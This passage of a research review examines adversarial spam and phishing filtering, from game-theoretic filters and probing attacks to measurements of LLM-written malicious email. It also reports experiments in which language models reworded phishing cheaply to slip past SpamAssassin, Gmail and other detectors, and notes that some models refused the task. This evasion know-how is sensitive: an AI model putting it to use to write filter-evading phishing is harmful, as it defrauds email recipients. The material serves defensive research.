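The operator replies by allowing for the chance that a message is a disguise. An ordinary naive Bayes filter estimates how probable a message is among unaltered attacks. Dalvi and colleagues replaced that estimate with a sum:

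P(message | attack, after disguise) = P(message | attack), if the attacker would send it unchanged, + Σ P(original | attack), over all originals whose cheapest disguise is this message

In the example, the original and the disguised wording happen to be equally probable among unaltered attacks, because 15% × 8% equals 12% × 10%. Counting this one original therefore doubles the estimate, which adds ln 2, about 0.7, to the score. The disguised scam's score rises from 6.4 to 7.1, so the filter blocks it.

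The formula also gives the original scam a probability of zero, because the scam is easy to disguise, so the new filter would deliver it. That makes sense only if every scammer uses the disguise. Guerra and colleagues found that some stick to old tricks, so an operator would have to keep the old filter running too.

### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on the linguists' mailing list that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. They simulated three kinds of attack, in which the spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totalling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when blocking one legitimate message counted as much as missing ten spam messages.

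| Attack | Missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam cut the ordinary filter's recall from 80% to zero, and the adversary-aware filter restored it completely. Replacing words with synonyms, the attack closest to rewriting with a language model, cut the ordinary filter's recall to 15%, and the adversary-aware filter raised it to only 66%. Neither filter wrongly blocked more than two legitimate messages.

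These numbers overstate how well both players would do in practice. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter, and the adversary-aware filter used almost exactly the right prices and budget for the spammer. The filter also assumed that spammers disguise whatever they can, so it treated an undisguised message that looked like spam as more likely to be innocent, which slightly reduced false positives.

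### Why methods for gradual drift fall short

Machine-learning researchers use *concept drift* to mean any change over time in the data a model classifies. The usual response is to retrain on recent data, which works if future data resemble it. Dalvi and colleagues objected that drift methods account for changes over time but not for changes caused by the classifier. When spammers adapt, their recent messages show how they responded to the old filter, and a new filter gives them a reason to change again.

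Their experiments show the difference between ordinary drift and a spammer who responds to the filter. To imitate drift, they trained filters on the linguists' mail and tested them on a separate collection of 1,431 emails. These filters did only slightly worse than filters trained on that collection. When the simulated spammer responded to the filter by adding words, the number of spam messages caught fell from 387 to none.

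Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns for many rounds, with the spammer adding words each time. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer filled each round's spam with words that had looked innocent in the round before, so the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then stopped using those words, and they looked innocent again.

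The same thing can happen to the invented scam. Suppose all scammers switch to "confirm" and "today". "Confirm" then appears in 24% of the newest attacks and "today" in 40%, while "verify" falls to 3% and "immediately" to 1%. The next table gives the scores after two kinds of retraining, with the threshold still at 6.9.

| Version of the scam | Before retraining | Retrained on new attacks only | Retrained on old and new attacks equally |
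|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| With "confirm" and "today" | 6.4 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| With "please" instead of "urgent" | 7.8 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

Retraining only on the new attacks blocks the disguise but lets the original through again at no cost to the scammer. Retraining on both blocks both, but the scammer can then get through by changing "urgent" to "please", which costs 3, the same as the first disguise. The filter would catch every attack it has seen, but the cost of evading it would not have risen.

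Retraining does settle down in some conditions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked these out for any model whose use changes the data it will meet. They wrote the data as D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. Repeated retraining reaches a stable model, one that further retraining would leave alone, if

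ε < γ / β

Here γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. If it is 1 or more, the guarantee no longer holds, and Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining never converges.

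In another simulation, loan applicants altered details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better credit score. When these changes were easy to make, ε was large. Retraining settled within a few rounds when changes were hard to make, but failed to settle when they were easy enough.

Real mail changes both because spammers respond to the filter and for outside reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models data in which only a part responds to the model and the rest changes for outside reasons. If half the data never respond, retraining can tolerate a response twice as strong as it could if all the data responded. It still has to keep up with the outside changes, which it does well when they are slow and badly when they are fast and erratic. This may help explain why the learning filters in Cormack and Lynam's trial held up, since few spammers can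 have been responding to filters on one person's inbox.

### What a spammer can learn by testing

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and learns only whether each test message passes. The attacker tries to find a passing message that is close to the spam they want to send, which may require far less knowledge than reconstructing the filter.

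They studied linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as naive Bayes does. For these they proved two results about attacks that need only a manageable number of tests, meaning one that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem:

- If the features are continuous numbers, the attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest possible cost. One feature is enough, the one with the most weight per unit of price.
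- If the features are yes-or-no, like the presence of a word, just finding out whether a given word can ever affect a verdict may be intractable. But if all changes cost the same, the attacker can still find a message that costs at most twice the minimum.

The factor of two comes from a counting argument. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would be worth more than some pair of the current changes combined, so the attacker could always improve the current disguise.

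Lowd and Meek tested this on filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate the two classes. When the simulated attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, the median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. The median disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and the worst needed 50% more. Finding a disguise took a median of about 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. When the attacker instead used a list of the 1,000 most common words, these medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000, but the disguises were somewhat longer.

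Whether so many tests are worthwhile depends on how many emails the spammer can get delivered as a result. In a companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered. For a filter that guards 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many.

The companion study examined spammers who leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words typical of legitimate mail. In the worked example, adding five words that are each twice as common in legitimate mail would lower the score from 10.1 to 6.6. Lowd and Meek found that adding 150 words or fewer could get half of the blocked spam past either filter without feedback. If the spammer could send test messages, 30 words were enough. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because many spammers had already tried them. The maximum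 entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes but was easier to beat with test messages, because it relied more on individual words.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was retraining. Under their strongest attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But Lowd and Meek didn't let the attacker search for new words against the retrained filter. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new word lists.

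Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed this and other early studies and recommended retraining filters regularly and denying spammers any feedback, such as delivery errors or remote images that show when someone has opened a message. But retraining can also make a filter less precise. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, as it began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

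Another defence is to stop counting any word as evidence that a message is legitimate. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers whose weights could not fall below zero, so that adding words could never lower a score. Their spam filter stopped every attack that relied on additions. Such classifiers usually lose some accuracy on ordinary mail because they have less information to use. In the worked example, "today" would weigh 0 instead of −0.7, and the minimum cost of a disguise would rise from 3 to 4. Fleshman and colleagues wanted to force attackers to remove or rewrite what gives them away, which is harder than adding words. They did not study wholly rewritten spam.

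### What language models change

A spammer with a language model can do that harder work easily. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, each change to a message has a cost and the costs add up, so ten changes cost far more than one. But a language model rewrites the whole message at once, and changing every word takes little more effort than changing a few.

Suppose a model can fully rewrite the scam for 2. This price is invented like the others, though some of the phishing tests discussed later include a measured cost. At the threshold of 6.9, the model saves the scammer only 1, because a disguise by hand cost 3. At 2.2, a disguise by hand cost 12 and wasn't worth making, but the model's version scores 1.5 and gets through for 2. Cheap rewriting therefore helps attackers most against filters that had kept them out by making evasion unprofitable. By the reasoning of Perdomo and colleagues,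 it also makes retraining less likely to settle, because attackers respond more strongly when changes are cheap.

The number of variants grows as well. The adversary-aware filter has to check which originals could have produced each message. That was quick in the synonym test because WordNet offers few synonyms per word. With a longer list of substitutes, the average film review in a standard collection has 6^108 possible versions, or about 10^84, according to *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021). Training on a random sample of them doesn't work well, because the sample misses the difficult cases. A language model can also reorder sentences and change the structure of the argument, which makes the number of possible versions even larger.

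Many variants are a problem only if the classifier scores them differently. The embedding-based detector from Hakim and colleagues did equally well on human-written and model-written phishing, which suggests that new wording alone did little to help the attackers.

Edits also used to weaken the message. Lowd and Meek scored each message by how far it departed from the version that makes the best sales pitch, and assumed that every change weakened the pitch. An operator might detect a good-word attack because the added words form a meaningless list, but Lowd and Meek pointed out that a spammer could avoid this by using a language model to turn the list into sentences. Current models can also replace most of a pitch's wording while keeping it persuasive.

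Even with better wording, a spammer is still limited in what they can change. A scam has to ask for something and give the victim a way to provide it, such as a link, a phone number or a bank account. The spammer can't remove these, because without them the scam earns nothing.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

Neither side knows the other's costs, as Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) replaced the values assumed to be known with probability distributions over the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs. They tested this on 4,601 emails, recording which of 54 words each contained and letting the spammer add at most one. Their filter's accuracy stayed above 87% even when they had misjudged how likely the spammer thought detection was, and it held up better than a filter built as if that estimate were exact. They kept the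 test small because a spammer who can add or remove any of the 54 words has 2^54 possible versions of an email to choose from, or about 18 quadrillion. With that many versions, the method has to rely on sampling or on limits to what the spammer can do.

The effort needed to adapt can also depend on the filter itself. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) notes that lax oversight can make a system easier to game, and that most research on strategic responses to classifiers assumes full information on both sides. An email provider that gives detailed reasons for rejecting a message may likewise make the next attempt easier.

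The main results of both papers also cover a single round against one attacker. Real filters face many spammers at once and change while the spammers are testing them. In the repeated game, Dalvi and colleagues kept the spammer's strategy simple by having the spammer treat every new filter as naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter is still useful after the filter is retrained.

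Finally, both analyses fix the list of features in advance. In Lowd and Meek's Hotmail experiment, the attacker could change only the body of the message, while the filters also used the subject line and headers. The search could not start in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, because the features outside the body had already determined the classification. The medians above exclude these runs. Dalvi and colleagues suggested letting people add new features in each round of the game. Mail providers did something similar when they added sender reputation and authentication.

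## How much malicious email is model-written

Language models make attacks easy to rewrite, but this affects a filter only if attackers use them, and an email carries no reliable record of who or what wrote it. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) made the first large-scale estimate of how much malicious email is model-written. The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks, analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

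### Mail from before ChatGPT as known human text

Hao and colleagues ran three authorship detectors on this mail. They couldn't check the results directly, because nobody knew for certain whether a person or a model had written any given email. To measure false positives, they used malicious email that arrived before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote those emails, so any that a detector flagged as model-written counted as a false positive. To measure how often the detectors missed model-written email, the researchers tested them on a varied set of emails generated with language models.

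Later mail can't serve as known human text. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 paper comparing model-written emails with real phishing, cautions that some of its real examples from 2023 onward may already be AI-assisted. Even the 2022 mail may include a little text from GPT-3, an earlier model. That would make the false-positive rate look slightly too high and the estimated share of model-written mail slightly too low.

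The share of emails that a detector flags is not yet an estimate of how many a model wrote, because the detector misses some model-written emails and flags some human ones:

flag rate = share × recall + (1 − share) × false-positive rate

Recall here means the share of model-written emails that the detector flags. Solving for the share gives the standard correction for an imperfect test:

share = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

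The two error rates in this formula come from the two kinds of test mail. The table shows the results three hypothetical detectors would give on the same mail.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Flag rate if models wrote 50% | Flag rate if models wrote 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 14.3% |
| B | 80% | 2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| C | 60% | 0.2% | 30.1% | 3.2% |

The three detectors' raw flag rates differ, but their corrected estimates are the same. For detector B in the first case, the corrected share is (41 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 50%. The correction matters most when model-written mail is rare. Without it, a true share of 5% would look nearly three times as large with detector A. Detector C's raw flag rate is a safe minimum for the share, because human-written mail can add at most 0.2 percentage points to it.

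Hao and colleagues estimate that models wrote about 51% of the spam and about 14% of the business email compromise messages in the collection in April 2025. They based these figures on the most precise of their three detectors and presented them as conservative lower bounds. All three detectors showed a steady rise in model-written email after ChatGPT's release.

The main weakness of these estimates is that they assume error rates measured on 2022 mail still hold in 2025. People may have started to write more like the models they read, or spammers may have moved to topics that confuse the detectors. Suppose detector B's false-positive rate had risen unnoticed from 2% to 12%. A flag rate of 41% would then mean a model-written share of 43% instead of 50%, and a flag rate of 13% would mean 1.5% instead of 14%. An error of that size would somewhat reduce an estimate like the one for spam and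 nearly eliminate one like that for business email compromise. A ten-point rise would be large, though, and is less likely for a very precise detector. Errors in recall probably make the estimates too low, because the detectors will miss more model-written mail if attackers edit the output by hand or use models that the researchers didn't test.

The gap between the two kinds of attack is plausible. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* points out that business email compromise depends on precision, and that the attacker typically asks one senior person, such as a finance chief, for a money transfer. Automation saves less work for someone who writes a few careful emails than for someone who sends millions. A short request also gives a detector less text to analyze, so part of the gap may come from the measurement.

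### Polish and variants

The researchers also found that the emails the detectors flagged as model-written were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than the rest, but did not differ significantly in urgency. Barracuda concluded that attackers mostly use models to refine their emails, and possibly their English, and have kept their old tactics. Hao said much the same in Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*.

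This changes a filter's task less than a new kind of scam would. Misspellings and broken grammar become less useful as evidence, but the emails still demand quick action. However, part of the result may be circular. If authorship detectors respond to formal, correct prose, the emails they flag will be formal and correct no matter who wrote them. This problem is less likely to affect the finding about urgency.

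Some of the flagged spam consisted of reworded versions of a single message. Barracuda thinks attackers are testing which wording gets past defences and draws the most clicks. But the variants don't show that anyone compared the results. Spammers might reword messages simply because identical copies are easy to filter. The distinction matters for the analysis of adaptive attackers, because only spammers who act on the results are learning about the filter.

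In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao also said that attackers use AI to evade spam filters. That may well be their aim, but these emails can't show whether it works, because Barracuda had caught them all.

### The mail that got through

This is the main limit of the estimate. Suppose attackers send 10,000 emails, half of them written by models. The table shows how the model-written share would differ between caught and missed mail for three hypothetical filters.

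| Recall on human-written attacks | Recall on model-written attacks | Model-written share of caught mail | Model-written share of missed mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 46% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 54% | 20% |

The model-written share of caught mail barely changes, while the model-written share of missed mail ranges from 20% to 80%. An estimate that about 51% of caught spam is model-written therefore can't show whether model-written spam is harder or easier to catch than human-written spam. It is still a reasonable guide to the model-written share of all spam, provided the filter catches most spam of both kinds.

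Measuring how much of the malicious email that filters miss is model-written requires a sample of that email. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied phishing that had passed every layer of security at five companies and that employees reported over a ten-month period. Running calibrated authorship detectors on such a sample would show whether models wrote a larger share of the missed mail than of the caught mail. The sample would still leave out emails that fooled every recipient, and those may be the best written.

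### Estimates since April 2025

Barracuda (2026) noted that MIT Technology Review was still citing the April 2025 estimate in February 2026. That same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly using AI and had become more productive at research on targets, social engineering and malware development. This supports the idea that attackers' use of AI kept growing after April 2025, but a gain in productivity can't be converted into a share of messages.

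Many of the much higher percentages in circulation come from KnowBe4, a company that sells email security and staff training. According to Security Today's *82 Percent of Phishing Emails Used AI* (2025), KnowBe4 found that 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed between September 2024 and February 2025 "exhibited some use of AI". A year later the figure was nearly 86%, but The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026) gives it as a share of phishing campaigns rather than emails. The company's press release, published as TechIntelPro's *KnowBe4 Research Finds 86% of Phishing Attacks Are AI-Driven* (2026), refers to attacks rather than campaigns and calls them "AI driven" rather than saying they showed "some use" of AI.

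Other writers have changed the meaning further. Chen and colleagues cite the 2025 figure as the share of phishing emails that "incorporate LLMs", although AI can also mean a generated image or a cloned voice. The email-authentication company AutoSPF quotes ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, as writing that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering. "Reportedly" suggests that ENISA was repeating someone else's number.

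| Source | Period | Figure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | April 2025 | at least about 51% | spam that Barracuda caught | model-written text |
| Hao and colleagues | April 2025 | about 14% | business email compromise that Barracuda caught | model-written text |
| KnowBe4, in Security Today | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% | phishing emails | "some use of AI" |
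| KnowBe4, in The Register | six months to April 2026 | nearly 86% | phishing campaigns | some use of AI |

Counting campaigns instead of messages can greatly change the measured share of attacks that use AI. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that sent 28,491 emails in 461 campaigns. One campaign accounted for 8,037 of those emails, or 28%. If that had been the only campaign without AI, the group would have used AI in 99.8% of its campaigns but only 72% of its emails.

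Even the trend in KnowBe4's figures is unclear. MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* reports that the 82.6% was a 53.5% increase on the year before. The earlier figure was about 54% if that increase is relative, or 29% if it is in percentage points. Comparing any of these numbers with those of Hao and colleagues would require knowing what KnowBe4 counts as use of AI and how often its method flags email sent before ChatGPT's release. The gap between 51% and 82.6% is not evidence that phishers use models more than other spammers do.

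### How much legitimate writing is model-written

Filters also receive legitimate mail written with the help of models. The best estimates of how common this is are the figures given earlier for peer reviews and medical abstracts. Researchers and reviewers are not typical office workers, so these figures are only a rough guide to business mail.

Mimecast, another email security company, built a classifier to distinguish human from AI writing, using test data that included 70,000 human-written emails and 17,000 synthetic ones. *How ChatGPT Upended Email* reports that when Mimecast applied the classifier to a sample of email, it found that AI-written messages were becoming more common. Mimecast didn't look for malicious messages in particular, so the increase could come from newsletters, colleagues, spammers or all of them.

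The unknown share of ordinary business mail that models write matters most for business email compromise. If it is also about 14%, the fact that a model wrote a message is not evidence of this fraud.

### What attackers gain

Attackers have reason to use models because the emails cost less and may work better. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, measured both cost and effectiveness in an experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. An automated system searched the web for each person's email address and had language models write a message based on what it found. For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Other employees received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset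 message written by people or a survey invitation written by a model.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, model-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, model-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other rates, it would be 10.4%.)

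The two generic emails did about equally well, with a difference well within chance. Their subjects differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of authors, but it gives no sign that a model's fluency increases clicks. Personalisation seems to matter more. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* similarly credits the advantage of emails based on social media posts mainly to the personal context and less to fluent writing.

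Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by models "almost triples" the click rate, but that figure compares different groups of people. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, and the model-written version had a click rate of roughly 6% to 8%, depending on how much information there was. Compared with that baseline, personalisation raised the click rate by about half. The control groups had only around 100 people for each email and level of information, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

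More information about a person did not make the attack more effective. The click rate was 12.7% among people with the least public information, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% among those with the most. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models lost personal details when they paraphrased long profiles. The evidence for this is weak, because the typical email reused 17% of the profile's words in the group with the most public information and 18% in the other two. People with a large public presence may instead be warier of unexpected invitations.

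The human expert got more than twice as many clicks per email as the models did. The size of this advantage varies between experiments. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found click rates of 54% for both human experts and a fully automated system, 56% for AI with human help and 12% for a control group. But the study had 101 participants in four groups, so a single click changed a group's rate by about four percentage points. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that run on an attacker's own hardware, and they consider their result a minimum for what stronger models could do.

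The difference in cost is much clearer. Generating 4,010 personalised emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor and cost around $120, or 3 cents each. At a click rate of 10%, each click cost the attacker about 30 cents, whereas the expert needed nearly half an hour of work per click. In the spammer's game, a rewrite therefore takes almost no effort, and the emails are less persuasive only when compared with those of a skilled person, whom few spammers could afford to employ.

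The recipients had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered these click rates. The emails were certain to reach their inboxes because the university had set its spam filter to let them through.

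## Spam and phishing filters tested on model-written messages

We can't tell from the German phishing exercise how many of its emails a working filter would have stopped. Other researchers had language models write or reword malicious emails and then ran filters on them.

### Two experiments from 2024

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword old spam from SpamAssassin's public collection and checked whether SpamAssassin still caught it. They tested the spam first with its original headers, apart from the addresses and date, and then with only a few basic headers, such as the sender, subject and date, so that the verdict would depend mainly on the text.

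The researchers reworded only the spam that SpamAssassin had already caught. For comparison, they ran a simple program that replaced individual spam-like words with milder ones.

| | Full headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam tested before any change | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Caught | 1,457 (62%) | 189 (9%) |
| Caught spam that got through after word substitution | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 |
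| Caught spam that got through after rewording by the model | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

The paper's abstract compares 73.7% with 0.4%, but these figures come from different columns. Within the same column, the comparisons are 73.7% with 0% and 9.4% with 0.4%. Rewording worked much better than word substitution in both.

Removing the headers lowered SpamAssassin's recall far more than rewording did. With minimal headers, 91% of the spam got through before the model reworded anything, and the 73.7% is a share of the few messages that SpamAssassin still caught. If the messages missing from the second test would have behaved like the rest, rewording lowered recall on the whole collection from about 62% to 56% with full headers and from about 9% to 2% with minimal headers, a loss of six or seven percentage points. The true loss may be slightly smaller, because nobody checked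 whether rewording would have helped SpamAssassin catch some of the spam it had missed.

In the experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded 1,443 messages for $2.45, or 0.17 cents each, and a spammer can send each version to thousands of people. The choice of model also mattered to the attacker, because GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of the requests and GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. The reworded messages stayed fairly close in meaning to the originals, with an average embedding similarity of 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same, but that doesn't show whether they would still have led to sales.

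Josten and Weis warn that the age of the spam, almost 20 years, may explain part of the result. They also used SpamAssassin's default settings and don't mention training its learning component. Despite the paper's title, the test may therefore measure SpamAssassin's hand-written rules more than naive Bayes.

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Gmail, SpamAssassin and the commercial email security product Proofpoint. They also trained naive Bayes, logistic regression and support vector machine (SVM) classifiers on word frequencies in other emails from the same collections. Logistic regression and the SVM, like the maximum entropy filter described earlier, set their word weights to separate the two classes.

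The test mail came from two public collections. The Nazario collection supplied 600 phishing and 600 legitimate emails, and Nigerian Fraud, which consists mostly of financial scams, supplied 400 of each. GPT-4o rewrote the phishing emails in two ways, with and without worked examples. The legitimate emails and the sender details stayed the same, so the test isolated the effect of rewriting the phishing text. The table shows how many phishing emails each filter missed.

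| Filter | Nazario, original | Nazario, rewritten without examples | Nazario, rewritten with examples | Nigerian Fraud, original | Nigerian Fraud, rewritten without examples | Nigerian Fraud, rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 | 4 | 49 | 51 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 | 1 | 27 | 24 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 | 4 | 43 | 60 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 | 12 | 51 | 64 |
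| SVM | 45 | 67 | 179 | 10 | 57 | 82 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 | 7 | 65 | 73 |

Every filter missed more phishing after rewriting. On the Nazario emails, Gmail's recall fell from 98% to 93% without examples and to about 80% with them. Naive Bayes fell from 94% to 70%. Proofpoint held up best on the Nigerian Fraud emails, where it still caught 94% after the rewriting with examples. (These figures differ slightly from the recall printed in the paper, whose tables appear to swap the counts of correct verdicts on phishing and on legitimate mail.)

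Most of these losses are larger than the six or seven points in the SpamAssassin experiment, but the filters still caught most of the rewritten phishing. Before any rewriting, SpamAssassin caught 96% of the Nazario phishing in one experiment but only 62% of its own project's old spam with full headers in the other.

Gmail's results are hard to apply to real inboxes. The researchers sent the emails themselves, so Gmail couldn't use the history of a real attacker's servers. It also flagged 27 of the 600 legitimate Nazario emails. That rate, 4.5%, would be too high for everyday use and suggests that the test emails differed from the mail Gmail normally handles. The original phishing emails were also public, so Gmail may have already processed them or close copies. If so, rewriting them would have made them harder to recognize as known phishing emails, in addition to removing the suspicious wording.

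### New mail from a model against old mail from people

Both experiments changed existing attacks, whereas *E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to create a whole collection. Its system, E-PhishGEN, invents companies and employees, then writes both legitimate and phishing emails to those employees. The English part has 5,996 phishing and 5,506 legitimate emails. Because a model wrote both kinds, a detector can't tell them apart just by recognising machine-written text.

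The team trained six kinds of detector on eight older email collections. Five used word frequencies, and the sixth was DistilBERT, a small neural language model. They averaged an F1 of 0.94 to 0.99 when tested on mail from the collection they had trained on. On the E-PhishGEN emails, detectors trained on a single collection scored between 0 and 0.73, and no detector trained on all eight scored above 0.75.

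Those scores are even worse than they look, because 52% of the English emails are phishing and a program that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.69. The detectors trained on one of the collections, which is 80% phishing, all scored between 0.69 and 0.71, so they may have been flagging nearly every message.

Machine authorship can't be the only cause of the poor results, because the detectors also did badly when they were trained on one older collection and tested on another. A logistic regression classifier scored 0.98 on mail from the collection it was trained on and 0.29 on mail from a different one. Naive Bayes fell from 0.83 to 0.01 between the same two collections. Most of the older mail dates from before 2010, and the collections often label ordinary spam as phishing. A detector trained on advertisements from 2005 would probably struggle with a modern request for a work password,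 whether a person or a model wrote it.

One result suggests that the new emails were unusually hard to classify. A simple neural network trained on seven of the older collections scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on the eighth. These scores are somewhat inflated because two of the collections appear twice in slightly different versions. Still, combining old collections helped much more with other old mail than with the E-PhishGEN emails. The difference could come from the author, the date or the office setting, which the experiment doesn't separate.

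Pajola and colleagues also asked 14 large language models to judge the emails, without training them for the task. Twelve had F1 scores of at least 0.8, and the best, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about 0.95. That is a large improvement, but F1 doesn't show the false-positive rate. On this mix, a model that scored 0.8 could have caught all the phishing but wrongly flagged about half of the legitimate emails, and one that scored 0.95 could still have flagged 11% of them.

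Language models used as detectors in the experiment by Afane and colleagues also missed more phishing emails after rewriting. In one test, GPT-4 missed 5 of 400 original phishing emails and 47 after the rewriting with examples. Gemini's misses rose from 11 to 124. These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that a detector can understand language well and still rely on suspicious wording.

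### Ten detectors and many kinds of model-written mail

The survey by Chen and colleagues includes a broader and more recent test of five detectors from academic papers and five from industry, all run as released, without further training. The test emails came from public collections that were published in the previous three years and that the detectors' makers had not reported using for training.

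Nine of the ten filters had a lower MCC on model-written mail than on human-written mail, though the collections also differed in other ways. SecureNet, the best on human-written mail, fell from 0.7791 to 0.5276, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. Only Email Agent improved, from 0.2174 to 0.2749.

The losses were less uniform than a count of nine out of ten suggests. Two academic detectors, T5-Phishing and PiMRef, scored about 0.08 on human-written mail, which is hardly better than guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. PiMRef also relies partly on information such as senders' identities and link domains, which may have been missing from the test mail. Rspamd, an open-source filter, fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. Such losses are not inevitable, since Hakim and colleagues' word-frequency classifier caught 91.7% of model-written phishing.

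Two more controlled comparisons give better evidence. In one, Chen and colleagues applied three published rewriting procedures to the same 1,600 phishing messages. One mainly replaced words with synonyms, another followed fixed rules, and the third let a language model rewrite fairly freely. The table shows the MCC of five detectors after word replacement and after free rewriting.

| Detector | Word replacement | Free rewriting |
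|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| XGBoost | 0.17 | 0.00 |

ScamLLM did no better than chance on freely rewritten messages, but SpamAssassin did better on them than on messages with words replaced. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also counts verdicts on legitimate mail, so these scores alone don't prove that the rewriting caused the differences. But the researchers also compared which of the 1,600 phishing messages the detectors caught under each procedure, and the differences were much too large to be due to chance. Language-model rewrites therefore vary widely in how hard they are to detect, and the same rewrite can be hard for one detector and easy for another.

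The other comparison kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the language model that wrote the phishing messages. It used six models, most of them much newer than those in the 2024 experiments.

| Detector | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
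| ScamLLM | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
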